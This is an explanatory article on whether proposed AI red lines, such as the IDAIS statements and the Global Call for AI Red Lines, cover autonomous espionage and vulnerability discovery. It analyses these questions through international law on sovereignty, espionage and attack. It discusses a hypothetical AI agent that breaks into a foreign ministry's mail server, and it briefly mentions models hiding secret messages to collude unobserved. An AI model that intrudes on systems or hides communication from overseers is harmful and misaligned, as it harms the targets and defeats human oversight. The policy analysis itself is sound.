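# Whether autonomous espionage and vulnerability discovery count as cyberattacks under an AI red line

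## What would a red line against AI cyberattacks forbid?

An AI red line is an agreed ban on a use, behaviour or capability of AI that the parties consider unacceptable in any circumstances. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed several red lines, including bans on AI authority over nuclear launches, AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own. The proposals on cyberattacks do not settle what counts as a cyberattack, so autonomous espionage and vulnerability discovery could fall on either side of the line.

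Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on a computer instead of only answering questions) to read a foreign ministry's email. The agent breaks into the mail server and copies two years of messages without changing any files or stopping any machine from working. Now suppose a security company runs a similar agent only on its own computer, and the agent finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program by testing the company's own copy. Is either of these a cyberattack?

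Many people would readily call stealing emails a cyberattack, but international law does not prohibit espionage as such and mostly reserves the word "attack" for operations that injure, damage or disable. Defenders routinely look for flaws in software, and intruders need the same findings. A red line that covered both espionage and vulnerability discovery would affect the everyday work of governments and security firms, while one that covered neither would allow an AI system to do nearly everything an attacker does before causing damage or disruption.

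### The stages of an operation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not allow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about and so has no fix for. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Security specialists call the full sequence from preparation to final effect a kill chain, and they divide it in various ways. The table uses six stages to follow an operation against the ministry's mail server, carried one stage further than in the example above.

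| Stage | What the AI system does | Whose computer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Studies a copy of the mail-server program until it finds a vulnerability | The operator's own | Nothing outside the operator's machine |
| Writing an exploit | Turns the flaw into working code and tests it on the copy | The operator's own | Nothing outside the operator's machine |
| Entering (intrusion) | Runs the exploit against the ministry's server | The ministry's | **First unauthorised act** |
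| Moving through the network | Collects passwords and reaches further machines | The ministry's | More unauthorised access |
| Copying data (exfiltration) | Sends the email archive out | The ministry's | The ministry loses secrecy, but its systems still work |
| Disrupting | Deletes files, locks machines or shuts down a service | The ministry's | **First damage** |

The security company's agent stops after finding a flaw, two stages before anything unauthorised happens. The intelligence service's agent continues until it has copied data, one stage before any damage. Much of the disagreement is about whether lost secrecy is itself a kind of damage.

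Real operations do not always fit the table. An intruder with a stolen password needs no software flaw. A badly written exploit can crash the server it was supposed to open, so breaking in can itself cause damage. A denial-of-service attack disrupts a website without entering it, by flooding it with traffic until it stops responding. An intruder may also copy little or nothing and keep its access so that it could disrupt the system later. This is called pre-positioning, and the ministry's technicians would have trouble telling it from spying because the steps up to that point are the same.

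There are three obvious places to draw a line through this sequence. Harm-based wording forbids operations that cause a certain amount of damage. Access-based wording forbids unauthorised entry, whatever follows. Capability-based wording covers what a system can do, even if nobody ever uses it that way. The choice is not simply one of strictness, since a denial-of-service attack falls under a harm-based rule but not an access-based one, because it involves no unauthorised entry.

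Here, an AI system acts autonomously when it chooses and carries out the steps of a task without a human approving each one. A human may still have picked the target, written the instructions and read the results. The proposals differ in how much they emphasize autonomy, and none specifies how much human involvement would exempt an operation from the prohibition.

### What the proposals would prohibit

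The earliest and plainest of the four main texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued at their Beijing meeting in March 2024. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started this series of meetings in 2023. The statement's cyber clause is a single sentence, under which no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses ...". The four other red lines cover self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

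The sentence combines a test of capability ("able to") with a test of harm ("resulting in"). Because the first test concerns capability, a system could cross the line before anyone had lost money. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who should show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the red lines. But a developer who wanted to comply would not know what to measure, because the statement does not give a figure for "serious" or specify whose losses count.

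The copied email falls into this gap. A government may lose a great deal when a rival reads its negotiating position, even if there is no direct financial loss. Whether the red line forbids the theft depends partly on how one reads "cyberattacks". If the word covers any intrusion, a grave enough theft of secrets might qualify as "equivalent harm". If it covers only disruption, the email theft is excluded however much harm it does. The security company's agent executes no attack, but a system that can find a zero-day in a major program may have much of the ability needed to execute one, which would matter on a strict reading of "able to".

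The statement binds nobody. Its drafters called their list non-exhaustive and intended to extend it at later meetings.

A much larger group took up the general idea eighteen months later. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign they launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The call is four short paragraphs long and does not mention cyberattacks. The campaign's FAQ page lists them as one of ten examples of what a red line could look like. The organisers say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to negotiate the definitions. They have revised the page since the launch (it refers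 to events of 2026), so a signature from September 2025 is not evidence that the signatory supports the page's current wording on cyberattacks.

That wording would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The organisers then list what this includes at a minimum:

- mass social engineering, meaning the use of AI to trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords, where novices could carry it out;
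- autonomous attacks through the full kill chain against well-defended critical infrastructure;
- "zero-day vulnerability discovery and exploitation that systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

This wording is more specific than the Beijing sentence, and it raises different problems. It forbids releasing an agent, and an intelligence service that builds one and keeps it under its own control has arguably released nothing, whatever the agent then does to the ministry. "Critical infrastructure" is also undefined, and may or may not include a foreign ministry's mail server. But the item on passwords concerns theft of information, which damages nothing by itself, so the organisers cannot have had only destructive operations in mind.

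The item on zero-days comes closest to the security company's case. It depends on whether flaws are discovered and exploited faster than they are patched, which requires both writing a fix and getting users to install it. The item does not specify whether discovery alone would count, or whose patching speed is the standard. It is also in some tension with the opening phrase, because a flaw in a photo editor has little to do with critical infrastructure even if the maker never fixes it.

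The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the third text, shows how much a list of concerns can differ from a rule. Published in February 2026, it reports on a closed session on red lines that The Future Society held with 76 experts from 16 countries in December 2025. The session took place in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The unacceptable risks in cyberspace that participants named included AI systems for planning attacks autonomously, AI systems for the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and the exfiltration of sensitive datasets. An annex separately lists "autonomous zero-day discovery" without mentioning exploitation. Judging by these risks, both of the opening cases look like candidates for prohibition.

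The same participants discussed two red lines for this domain. One would ban the deployment of models that can hide secret messages in ordinary-looking output and so collude with each other unobserved. The other would strictly limit the access of outside companies' models to sensitive national or organisational data and infrastructure. Neither forbids an AI system from breaking into a network or looking for flaws. Even the exfiltration risk the report describes starts with a model that an organisation has let in and that then reaches data it should not, rather than with a foreign agent breaking in from outside. The Future Society also notes that the red lines in the report do not represent full consensus among the participants.

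The campaign's organisers say that the same six domains of unacceptable risk, including offensive cyber capabilities, came up independently in six workshops in five countries. This is decent evidence that experts agree on the domains, but it doesn't show that they agree on where in the kill chain the prohibition should begin. The Athens report suggests that one well-attended session did not reach that question.

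By April 2026 the IDAIS scientists had themselves moved away from a flat ban. Their London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April, dealt with AI-enabled attacks in particular. The full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news page that also carries the English original. The tone is urgent. The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they wrote that frontier AI systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. What they asked for, however, was a set of controls:

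- Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release. A legal compact should fix these thresholds, because voluntary commitments alone are not enough.
- Developers should give verified defenders early access, so that they can repair flaws before a model becomes widely available.
- For the most capable models, developers should check users' identities and watch for misuse.

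The delays need not be permanent. The London approach allows a system above the threshold to exist and the right people to use it. This is a change from Beijing, where the scientists wanted no system to have the ability at all. One plausible reason for the change is that, by the scientists' own account, systems had the ability by 2026. Under the London approach, defenders should also be able to discover flaws sooner than others, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on discovery itself.

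The London statement gives little guidance on the ministry's email. It uses the term "cyberattack capabilities" throughout without defining it, and its examples are all disruptive attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control. The danger it describes comes from individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental actors, which excludes intelligence services. It also leaves governments and developers to set the thresholds.

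### What governments had agreed by the deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have them in operation with robust enforcement by then. In their list of next steps, the organisers set a more modest goal for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. As of late November 2026, no government appeared to have agreed to a red line on AI cyberattacks, and even the more modest goal looked unattainable on this subject.

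In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, 22 political leaders observed that AI systems had been "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They objected to the access and did not mention damage, which would fit the ministry's case quite well. But they did not draw a red line. They asked for testing and common standards, and for UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which they did not specify. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch.

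The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not prohibit any kind of cyber operation. Leaders from nine countries, including Britain and France, and from nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. On 9 November they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse in cyberspace and elsewhere. They also saw value in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", but they left the classification of incidents to further work, so it is not clear whether a covert theft of email would count as one.

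In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's name for AI. The two sides had also discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that when Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Nothing in the reported terms concerns espionage or vulnerabilities.

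The Athens participants had partly expected this. They broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international constraints while they compete over AI, and they thought it more practical to build red lines into procurement, financing and sector-specific rules. UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons support their view. Those talks also had a 2026 deadline, which Secretary-General António Guterres had set for the start of negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that they closed on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, although activists noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty. A ban that touched espionage would ask states to give up something that many of them do routinely, and it is hard to see why it would move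 faster than talks on machines that kill people.

Three days after the weapons talks closed, Guterres asked for safeguards on a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The G20 summit in the United States, on the Athens participants' calendar for 14 and 15 December 2026, was still to come.

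## Does international law prohibit cyber espionage?

International law is usually read as not prohibiting cyber espionage, because no treaty bans spying in peacetime, states practise it widely, and lawyers commonly treat what international law does not prohibit as permitted. But spying has no general exemption from other rules, and the way an agency carries out an operation can break them. Copying a foreign ministry's email probably breaks at least one. These rules bind states, so they do not directly cover an AI system with no state behind it. When a state uses an AI system, the legal tests concern what the state did and to whom, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program chose each step.

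### Why the usual answer is no

International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A customary rule exists when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. In a March 2020 speech, Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Defense Department, observed that there is no anti-espionage treaty, and he took the many known cases of states spying as a sign that no customary rule forbids espionage. In his department's view, international law does not prohibit espionage as such "even when it involves some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory". The passage appears in *Peacetime cyber espionage*, part of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE).

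Lawyers usually trace the principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid to the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and France objected when Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, found no rule against the prosecution and held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. On this principle, a state may spy unless a rule prohibits it.

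The *Lotus* judgment also contains a passage that supports the case for prohibition. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, quotes the passage, which requires a state to have a permissive rule before it uses its power "in any form" on another state's territory. A state that photographs another country from orbit is not acting on that country's territory, so the *Lotus* principle clearly covers it. Breaking into a server located in the other country is harder to classify. If it counts as using power on that country's territory, the spying state has to identify a rule that permits it; otherwise, the victim has to identify a rule that prohibits it.

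The best-known attempt to answer this question is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), written by a group of legal experts and edited by Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war. The manual is not a treaty and does not bind states, so it carries weight only as far as the experts correctly described what states have accepted. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by states does not in itself violate international law, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so". As interface's *Cyber Red Flags* notes, the experts added that a single unlawful aspect makes the whole spying operation unlawful.

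The experts disagreed about whether spying can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Most thought that calling an operation espionage does not make it legal. A minority held that espionage is an exception to certain prohibitions because states have practised it for so long. The majority's view is stronger. International law recognises a short list of excuses, such as self-defence and necessity, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, another part of the Toolkit, finds no evidence that espionage has become one of them. For that to happen, states would have to claim the excuse openly, but they seldom admit to the operations.

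### The foreign ministry's mail server

*Scenario 02* is a worked example with facts similar to those of the ministry case. A military unit of State B sends targeted phishing messages to State A's consular officers abroad and collects their passwords through fake log-on pages. It uses the passwords to enter the mail server of State A's foreign ministry, gives itself wider privileges and moves on to other machines, including some in State A's embassies and consulates. For several months it can read the data of ministry staff, including senior officials. It copies more than 10 gigabytes of unclassified material but doesn't destroy or encrypt anything, and every service keeps running. Some days after the ministry announces the breach, State B publishes emails, procurement documents and internal memos online.

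Because the unit belongs to State B's armed forces, State B is responsible for the unit's actions, even those that exceeded orders. A state would probably also be responsible if its intelligence service's AI agent went beyond its instructions, although the rule was written with people in mind.

**Diplomatic and consular law** gives State A its firmest claim. The Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963 make the archives, documents and official correspondence of embassies and consulates inviolable wherever they are. Protection depends on the type of material, and the victim need not show any damage. In CCDCOE's analysis, State B broke this rule as soon as it entered the consular officers' accounts. Moving through the network and copying data continued the breach, at least where the servers held material belonging to State A's missions. Some of this material was on a server in State A's capital,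 but it was still protected.

CCDCOE argues that the rule against reading other states' diplomatic mail remains in force despite frequent violations, because victims regularly condemn the practice and the states that do it offer no legal justification.

The protection has limits. It covers the missions' correspondence, so a memo between two officials in the capital may fall outside it. It does not cover a defence ministry's weapon designs or a company's customer records. The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether every state must respect archives stored on private servers, or only the state hosting the mission. If only the host state must, a third country could copy an embassy's files from a commercial cloud service without breaking this rule. It is also unsettled whether documents stay protected after publication, though most of the experts thought they do not, because published documents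 are in fact no longer confidential.

**The prohibition of intervention** is a customary rule, which the International Court of Justice set out in its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua. A state breaks it by using coercion on a matter that another state is entitled to decide freely. Foreign policy is such a matter, so the ministry case depends on whether the operation is coercive. The Dutch government defines coercion as compelling a state to act, or refrain from acting, in a way it would not otherwise choose. Australia and New Zealand describe it slightly differently, as taking away the victim's control over the matter.

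Copying email is not coercive under either definition. State B only wanted information, and a ministry that has not noticed the theft is under no pressure to act. Publishing the email is a closer case, because State A may have to change its policies to limit the political damage. But State A would have trouble proving that State B sought a particular result rather than just mischief, and the link between the leak and any policy change might be too indirect. Threatening to publish the archive unless State A changed its vote at the United Nations would be much closer to coercion.

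**Human rights law** protects the people whose messages are read, but not the ministry itself. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence. CCDCOE raises it mainly in relation to the publication of staff members' personal details. Reading private messages for months would seem to engage the same right, but governments have long disagreed about whether they owe this duty to people outside their own territory.

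### Why so much depends on sovereignty

State A might also claim that the intrusion violated its territorial sovereignty. This claim matters most for a general answer because it could cover any break-in by a foreign state, whether the target is a consulate, a defence ministry or a chip manufacturer.

The Tallinn experts proposed that a cyber operation violates a state's sovereignty if it meets either of two tests. The first is how far the operation infringes the state's territorial integrity. Physical damage or injury is enough, and so is the loss of a machine's functions if someone has to repair or replace its parts. The experts could not agree about smaller effects, including whether merely placing malware in a system counts. An operation meets the second test if it interferes with or usurps an inherently governmental function, such as taxation, law enforcement or foreign relations.

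Under this test, whether State B's operation against the ministry was a violation depends on where its unit worked, even though the stolen files are the same either way. If the unit worked entirely from home, there was no violation, because it copied the data without altering it and the ministry went on conducting foreign relations as before. If part of the unit had worked from a hotel room in State A's capital, most of the experts would have found a violation, because State B's personnel would have been acting on foreign soil without permission, though a few would have made an exception for spying. An intelligence service that runs an AI agent from its own building is acting lawfully under this test.

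All of this assumes that sovereignty is a binding rule, which the British government denies. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, accepted sovereignty as a general principle but denied that it creates any specific prohibition on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. Britain kept this position in its statements of 2021 and 2022. As Chatham House explains the view, an intrusion that falls short of intervention may be unfriendly but does not break international law. On this view, even if the intruders had wiped the ministry's servers, State A would have no claim under sovereignty and would need to prove coercion, a use of force or a breach of some other rule.

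Few states have accepted Britain's view that sovereignty is not itself a rule of international law. According to Schmitt and Vihul's *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), the experts behind both the 2013 Tallinn Manual and its successor unanimously agreed that it is a rule. France, Germany and Canada have expressly rejected the British view, as Terry recounts, and Britain had to add a reservation when NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule.

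Those who agree that the rule exists still disagree about what breaks it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller distinguishes two camps in Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). Under "relative" sovereignty, an operation is unlawful only if it causes some harm in the target state. Under "pure" sovereignty, entering the computer without consent is enough. The table shows how these two views and the British view apply to an operation run from abroad.

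| View of sovereignty | Who holds it | Email copied, nothing damaged | Intrusion also wrecks the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principle, with no separate rule to break | United Kingdom | No breach | No breach, unless another rule applies |
| A rule with a threshold of harm ("relative") | Canada, Germany, the Netherlands | No breach | Breach |
| A rule against unauthorised entry ("pure") | African Union, France, Iran | **Breach** | Breach |

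The usual answer about quiet copying has lasted so long because the first two views both support it, although they conflict. The third view leads to the opposite answer.

### What governments have said

The United States has shifted its position but remained among the permissive states in the table. In his 2020 speech, Ney said that his department's view "shares similarities" with the British one. He found too little consistent state practice to support a general ban on entering foreign networks. He also said that the department's lawyers may consider how closely a proposed military cyber operation resembles intelligence work, which international law does not generally prohibit. The United States was more cautious in its official 2021 position. It accepted that an operation below the level of intervention could violate international law in certain circumstances, but maintained that remote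 operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves, especially when their effects are negligible.

The African Union took the opposite position in January 2024, when its Peace and Security Council adopted a common position for the 55 member states. The African Union's Assembly later endorsed it. Under paragraph 16, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, "any unauthorized access by a State" into computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it causes. The members gave a political reason as well as a legal one, arguing that requiring a minimum level of harm would in practice serve the most powerful states, given the gap in technical ability between states.

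Terry reports this as a statement that cyber espionage violates sovereignty. Paragraph 16 does not mention espionage, but that conclusion follows from it when the spy has to enter a computer in the target state, though not when an agency listens in on a cable in international waters. Under a separate paragraph, intercepting communications across borders may violate the right to privacy, and potentially the sovereignty of the state where the interception takes place. The members also reserved their position on diplomatic correspondence, so the text does not settle the question on which State A otherwise has its strongest claim.

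France and Iran had earlier come close to this view, but in more guarded terms. The French armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty", and Iran's general staff also used "may" in 2020. Heller includes Switzerland in this group, but CCDCOE places Switzerland closer to the Tallinn test.

Austria's statement of April 2024, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, is harder to classify. Austria begins from something like the Tallinn test but then says that cyber espionage within a state's territory, including industrial espionage against companies, may also violate sovereignty. In its example, State A spies on the foreign ministry of State B. State B discovers the intrusion and has to shut down the ministry's whole system and set up a temporary replacement while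 technicians clean it. Austria regards this as a violation, but the example doesn't make clear which part is decisive. If the shutdown is decisive, then whether the spying is lawful depends on how the victim responds, and spying that is never detected would be lawful.

Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* raises a similar difficulty about companies. Stealing a manufacturer's designs does not interfere with a governmental function or cause damage on the state's territory, so the Tallinn test gives no reason to call it a violation. Austria seems to treat the entry into the company's systems as the violation, though it does not quite say so.

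Costa Rica argues that some espionage should count as a violation of international law because it is often technically hard to tell whether an intruder in a government network is gathering data or preparing to interfere with the state's work, and malware left in the system threatens it either way. Pre-positioning is hard to distinguish from spying for the same reason. China goes further and says that no state "shall engage in ICT-enabled espionage" against others, where ICT means information and communications technology. By contrast, Just Security lists Canada, New Zealand and the United States as states that do not regard pure espionage as internationally wrongful.

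More than 30 states had published national statements by mid-2024, and most of those statements did not address espionage. In July 2026 EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted over 100 states that had published a position on international law in cyberspace, alone or jointly. Many of these states are included because of two collective texts, one from the African Union, which has 55 members, and one from the EU, which has 27. Among states that have taken a side, the "pure" view has a clear lead because of the African Union's statement. But custom also depends on what states do, and their practice supports that view much less.

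### The case that espionage is already unlawful

Terry, Heller and Russell Buchan, another scholar of international law, argue that the usual answer is wrong for espionage of this kind. Terry begins with the old rule that a state may not act on another's territory without consent, and shows that it has never required damage. A foreign aircraft that flies over a country without permission violates that country's sovereignty even if it harms nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, senior State Department officials called its presence a clear violation of sovereignty and international law, although nobody claimed it had damaged anything. Police who investigate a crime in another country without its consent break the same rule.

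Terry next argues that a remote intrusion takes place on the victim's territory. The operator may sit at home, but the servers are in the target state, and the operator manipulates the software and copies the data there. The intrusion is also an exercise of government power, since the target's own authorities would often need a court order to read the same files. If all this is right, anyone who wants a harm threshold for cyberspace has to show that states have created one, because general rules apply to new technology from the start, as the International Court of Justice confirmed for nuclear weapons in 1996.

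Defenders of the usual answer can dispute the comparison with aircraft. A balloon is physically in the airspace, whereas a remote operator sends only signals, and the United States argued in 2021 that the internet's design leads to some encroachment on other jurisdictions. This is fair for ordinary traffic, and even Austria accepts that data may pass through a country's networks without violating international law. The argument is weaker for a break-in, because the operator makes a particular machine in the target state do what its owner has forbidden.

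Terry has more trouble with the argument from state practice. Ney pointed to many states' public silence about countless known intrusions into foreign networks, and concluded that states had not formed a common view against them. Terry replies that major cyber powers do oppose a harm threshold. He includes China and Russia because both rejected the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, over a clause that in some circumstances lets one state access data in another without that state's consent. This evidence is rather weak, because a government can object to foreign police reading its data without believing that its own spying is unlawful. Terry himself describes both countries as well known for massive cyber-espionage operations.

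Silence does not prove permission either, because spying is secret and victims may have their own reasons not to make a legal complaint, such as an intelligence service that does the same thing. Frequent breaches also cannot easily abolish a rule when those responsible never defend them as lawful. CCDCOE applies this reasoning to diplomatic mail, but a treaty explicitly protects diplomatic mail, while what sovereignty requires online is disputed. Heller concedes that most scholars side with the Tallinn Manual. Since 2024, though, it has been difficult to describe their view as generally accepted by states, and the law on remote intrusions is better called unsettled than permissive.

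### Economic espionage

Some governments have tried to separate spying for national security from stealing trade secrets to help domestic companies. In 2015, the G20 countries declared that no state should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States and China had made a similar pledge to each other two months earlier.

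These are political commitments. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that they have not become customary international law, and the Tallinn experts saw no legal distinction between economic and other cyber espionage. In the same year, a UN expert group drew up norms for state behaviour online but did not include one on economic espionage. There is also no consensus that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects trade secrets against a foreign government's spies.

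A company injured by cyber espionage may have no legal remedy, because a state can normally claim immunity in another country's courts. Some lawyers argue that a state should lose that immunity when it steals designs for commercial gain, because that is a commercial act. It is unclear whether a court would agree, or whether an investment treaty would help where one exists. General international law thus gives a company less protection than it gives a consulate, even though a company's losses are usually easier to express in money. The African Union's rule would protect both equally, because it covers any infrastructure on a state's territory, whoever owns it.

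### What "not prohibited" means

Even where international law does not prohibit cyber espionage, the target state's own law usually makes it a crime, and an operator who later travels there can be imprisoned. The African Union's 2014 cybersecurity convention requires its parties to criminalise gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorised access to a computer system. The spying state typically has its own laws limiting what its intelligence services may do abroad.

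The gap does affect how a victim may respond. Any state may answer an unfriendly act with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. If the spying also broke international law, the victim can demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. Whether the theft broke a rule could therefore decide whether State A may lawfully disable the machines in State B from which the operation came.

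States can also create a prohibition where none exists. The *Lotus* principle concerns what states may do until they agree otherwise, so Terry and Ney could both accept a treaty banning AI systems from breaking into foreign networks, whatever they think of the present law. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and it would affect them very differently. For members of the African Union, a ban on unauthorised entry by state-run AI would largely repeat what they say the law already requires, while the United States and Britain would give up a freedom they have taken care to preserve.

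## When does international law call a cyber operation an attack?

International law mostly uses "attack" for operations that injure people or damage objects, and several states would add operations that disable a system. Copying data and looking for software flaws do none of these things, so a red line that took its definition of "cyberattack" from this law would exclude both. It would also exclude much ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays.

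People often confuse three legal terms, and a cyber operation can meet the test for one but not another. "Use of force" and "armed attack" come from the UN Charter and concern whether one state has broken the peace and whether the other may fight back. "Attack" comes from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, and determines which rules soldiers must follow once an armed conflict has begun.

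### Use of force, armed attack and attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so lawyers ask whether a cyber operation is comparable in scale and effects to an armed one. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, a worked example about hospitals, describes an emerging consensus that an operation likely to kill or injure people or physically damage property meets this test. France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that an operation without physical effects might also meet it, depending on how serious its consequences are and whether it is military in nature. But as of 2022, no state had called a non-destructive operation against its own critical infrastructure a use of force.

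A state's use of force is unlawful unless the Security Council authorised it, the state was defending itself, or the state where it happened had consented. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force, binds only states, as do the rules that limit espionage.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved this term for the gravest uses of force. The United States has long rejected that distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. The victim of an armed attack may respond with bombs as well as cyber operations, and its allies may join in. NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) covers the conditions for self-defence, which include necessity, proportionality and reporting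 to the Security Council. States have good reason to keep the threshold for an armed attack high, because if stealing email met it, many governments would already have legal grounds for war with each other.

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition applies only during an armed conflict, regardless of who started it. An attack in this sense can be lawful, as bombing an ammunition depot usually is.

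When an operation counts as an attack, rules that protect civilians apply. The attacker must aim only at military objectives (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must check the target and take other steps to limit civilian harm (precautions). According to *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, armed forces conducting an operation that falls short of an attack must still direct it at military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians, but they need not apply the proportionality rule. The duty to direct such operations at military objectives has exceptions, since espionage may be directed at civilians.

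In the law of war, certain rules apply when an operation counts as an "attack." A red line that borrowed this term would instead prohibit everything the term covers, including currently lawful operations against military targets.

### Why copying data falls outside Rule 92

Rule 92 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Rule 30 in the 2013 edition) adapts Article 49 to computers. It defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation, offensive or defensive, that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A command counts as an attack if its expected effects are violent, even though typing it is not. Indirect effects count too. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of an operation against an electricity network that cuts off a hospital's power and kills patients in intensive care.

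Copying a file has no violent effect for Rule 92 to catch, because lost secrecy is neither an injury nor damage to an object.

Several states that otherwise read "attack" broadly explicitly exclude spying. Germany counts harmful effects on stored information as an attack, but not "mere intrusion into foreign networks and the copying of data". Costa Rica, which has one of the widest definitions of any state, also excludes intrusion and exfiltration. France excludes hacking a system to gather data and adds that most of its own wartime cyber operations consist of gathering information, so it was unlikely to choose a definition that made most of its operations attacks.

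Pakistan may be an exception. Its 2023 statement says that uses of technology that undermine the confidentiality of critical civilian infrastructure, such as health, "constitute a cyber-attack". Stealing patient records seems to fit. However, Pakistan also says that these uses "must be outlawed", so it is not entirely clear whether it is describing the present law or asking for a new one.

Stolen data can also get people killed. In 2022, intruders gained access to the names, locations and contact details of missing people, detainees and unaccompanied children held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that such breaches compromise the safety of the people the organisation serves. If an army copied such a list to find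 and kill the people on it, the killing would be an attack. Whether the copying would also be an attack depends on how broadly "reasonably expected" is interpreted, and CCDCOE notes that there has been little discussion of the phrase's limits.

This part of the test is harder to apply when an AI agent chooses its own steps. An operator who sends an agent to copy files may not foresee that it will disable a machine along the way. The more freedom the agent has, the less the operator's plan helps in judging what one could reasonably expect.

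Vulnerability discovery is much easier to classify, because a company or an army that looks for flaws on its own computer has done nothing to an adversary, whatever it intends to do later. Rule 92 imposes no limits on such discovery at this stage. The ICRC lists vulnerability discovery among the tasks AI tools can now perform and worries that faster discovery and exploitation will increase harm to civilians. It asks states to consider whether existing law is sufficient or "additional limits are needed".

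### When a system stops working but nothing breaks

The largest dispute about Article 49 is whether disabling a computer counts as damaging it. Lawyers call this the loss-of-functionality debate. It matters because few known cyber operations have caused physical harm, while many have stopped services from working.

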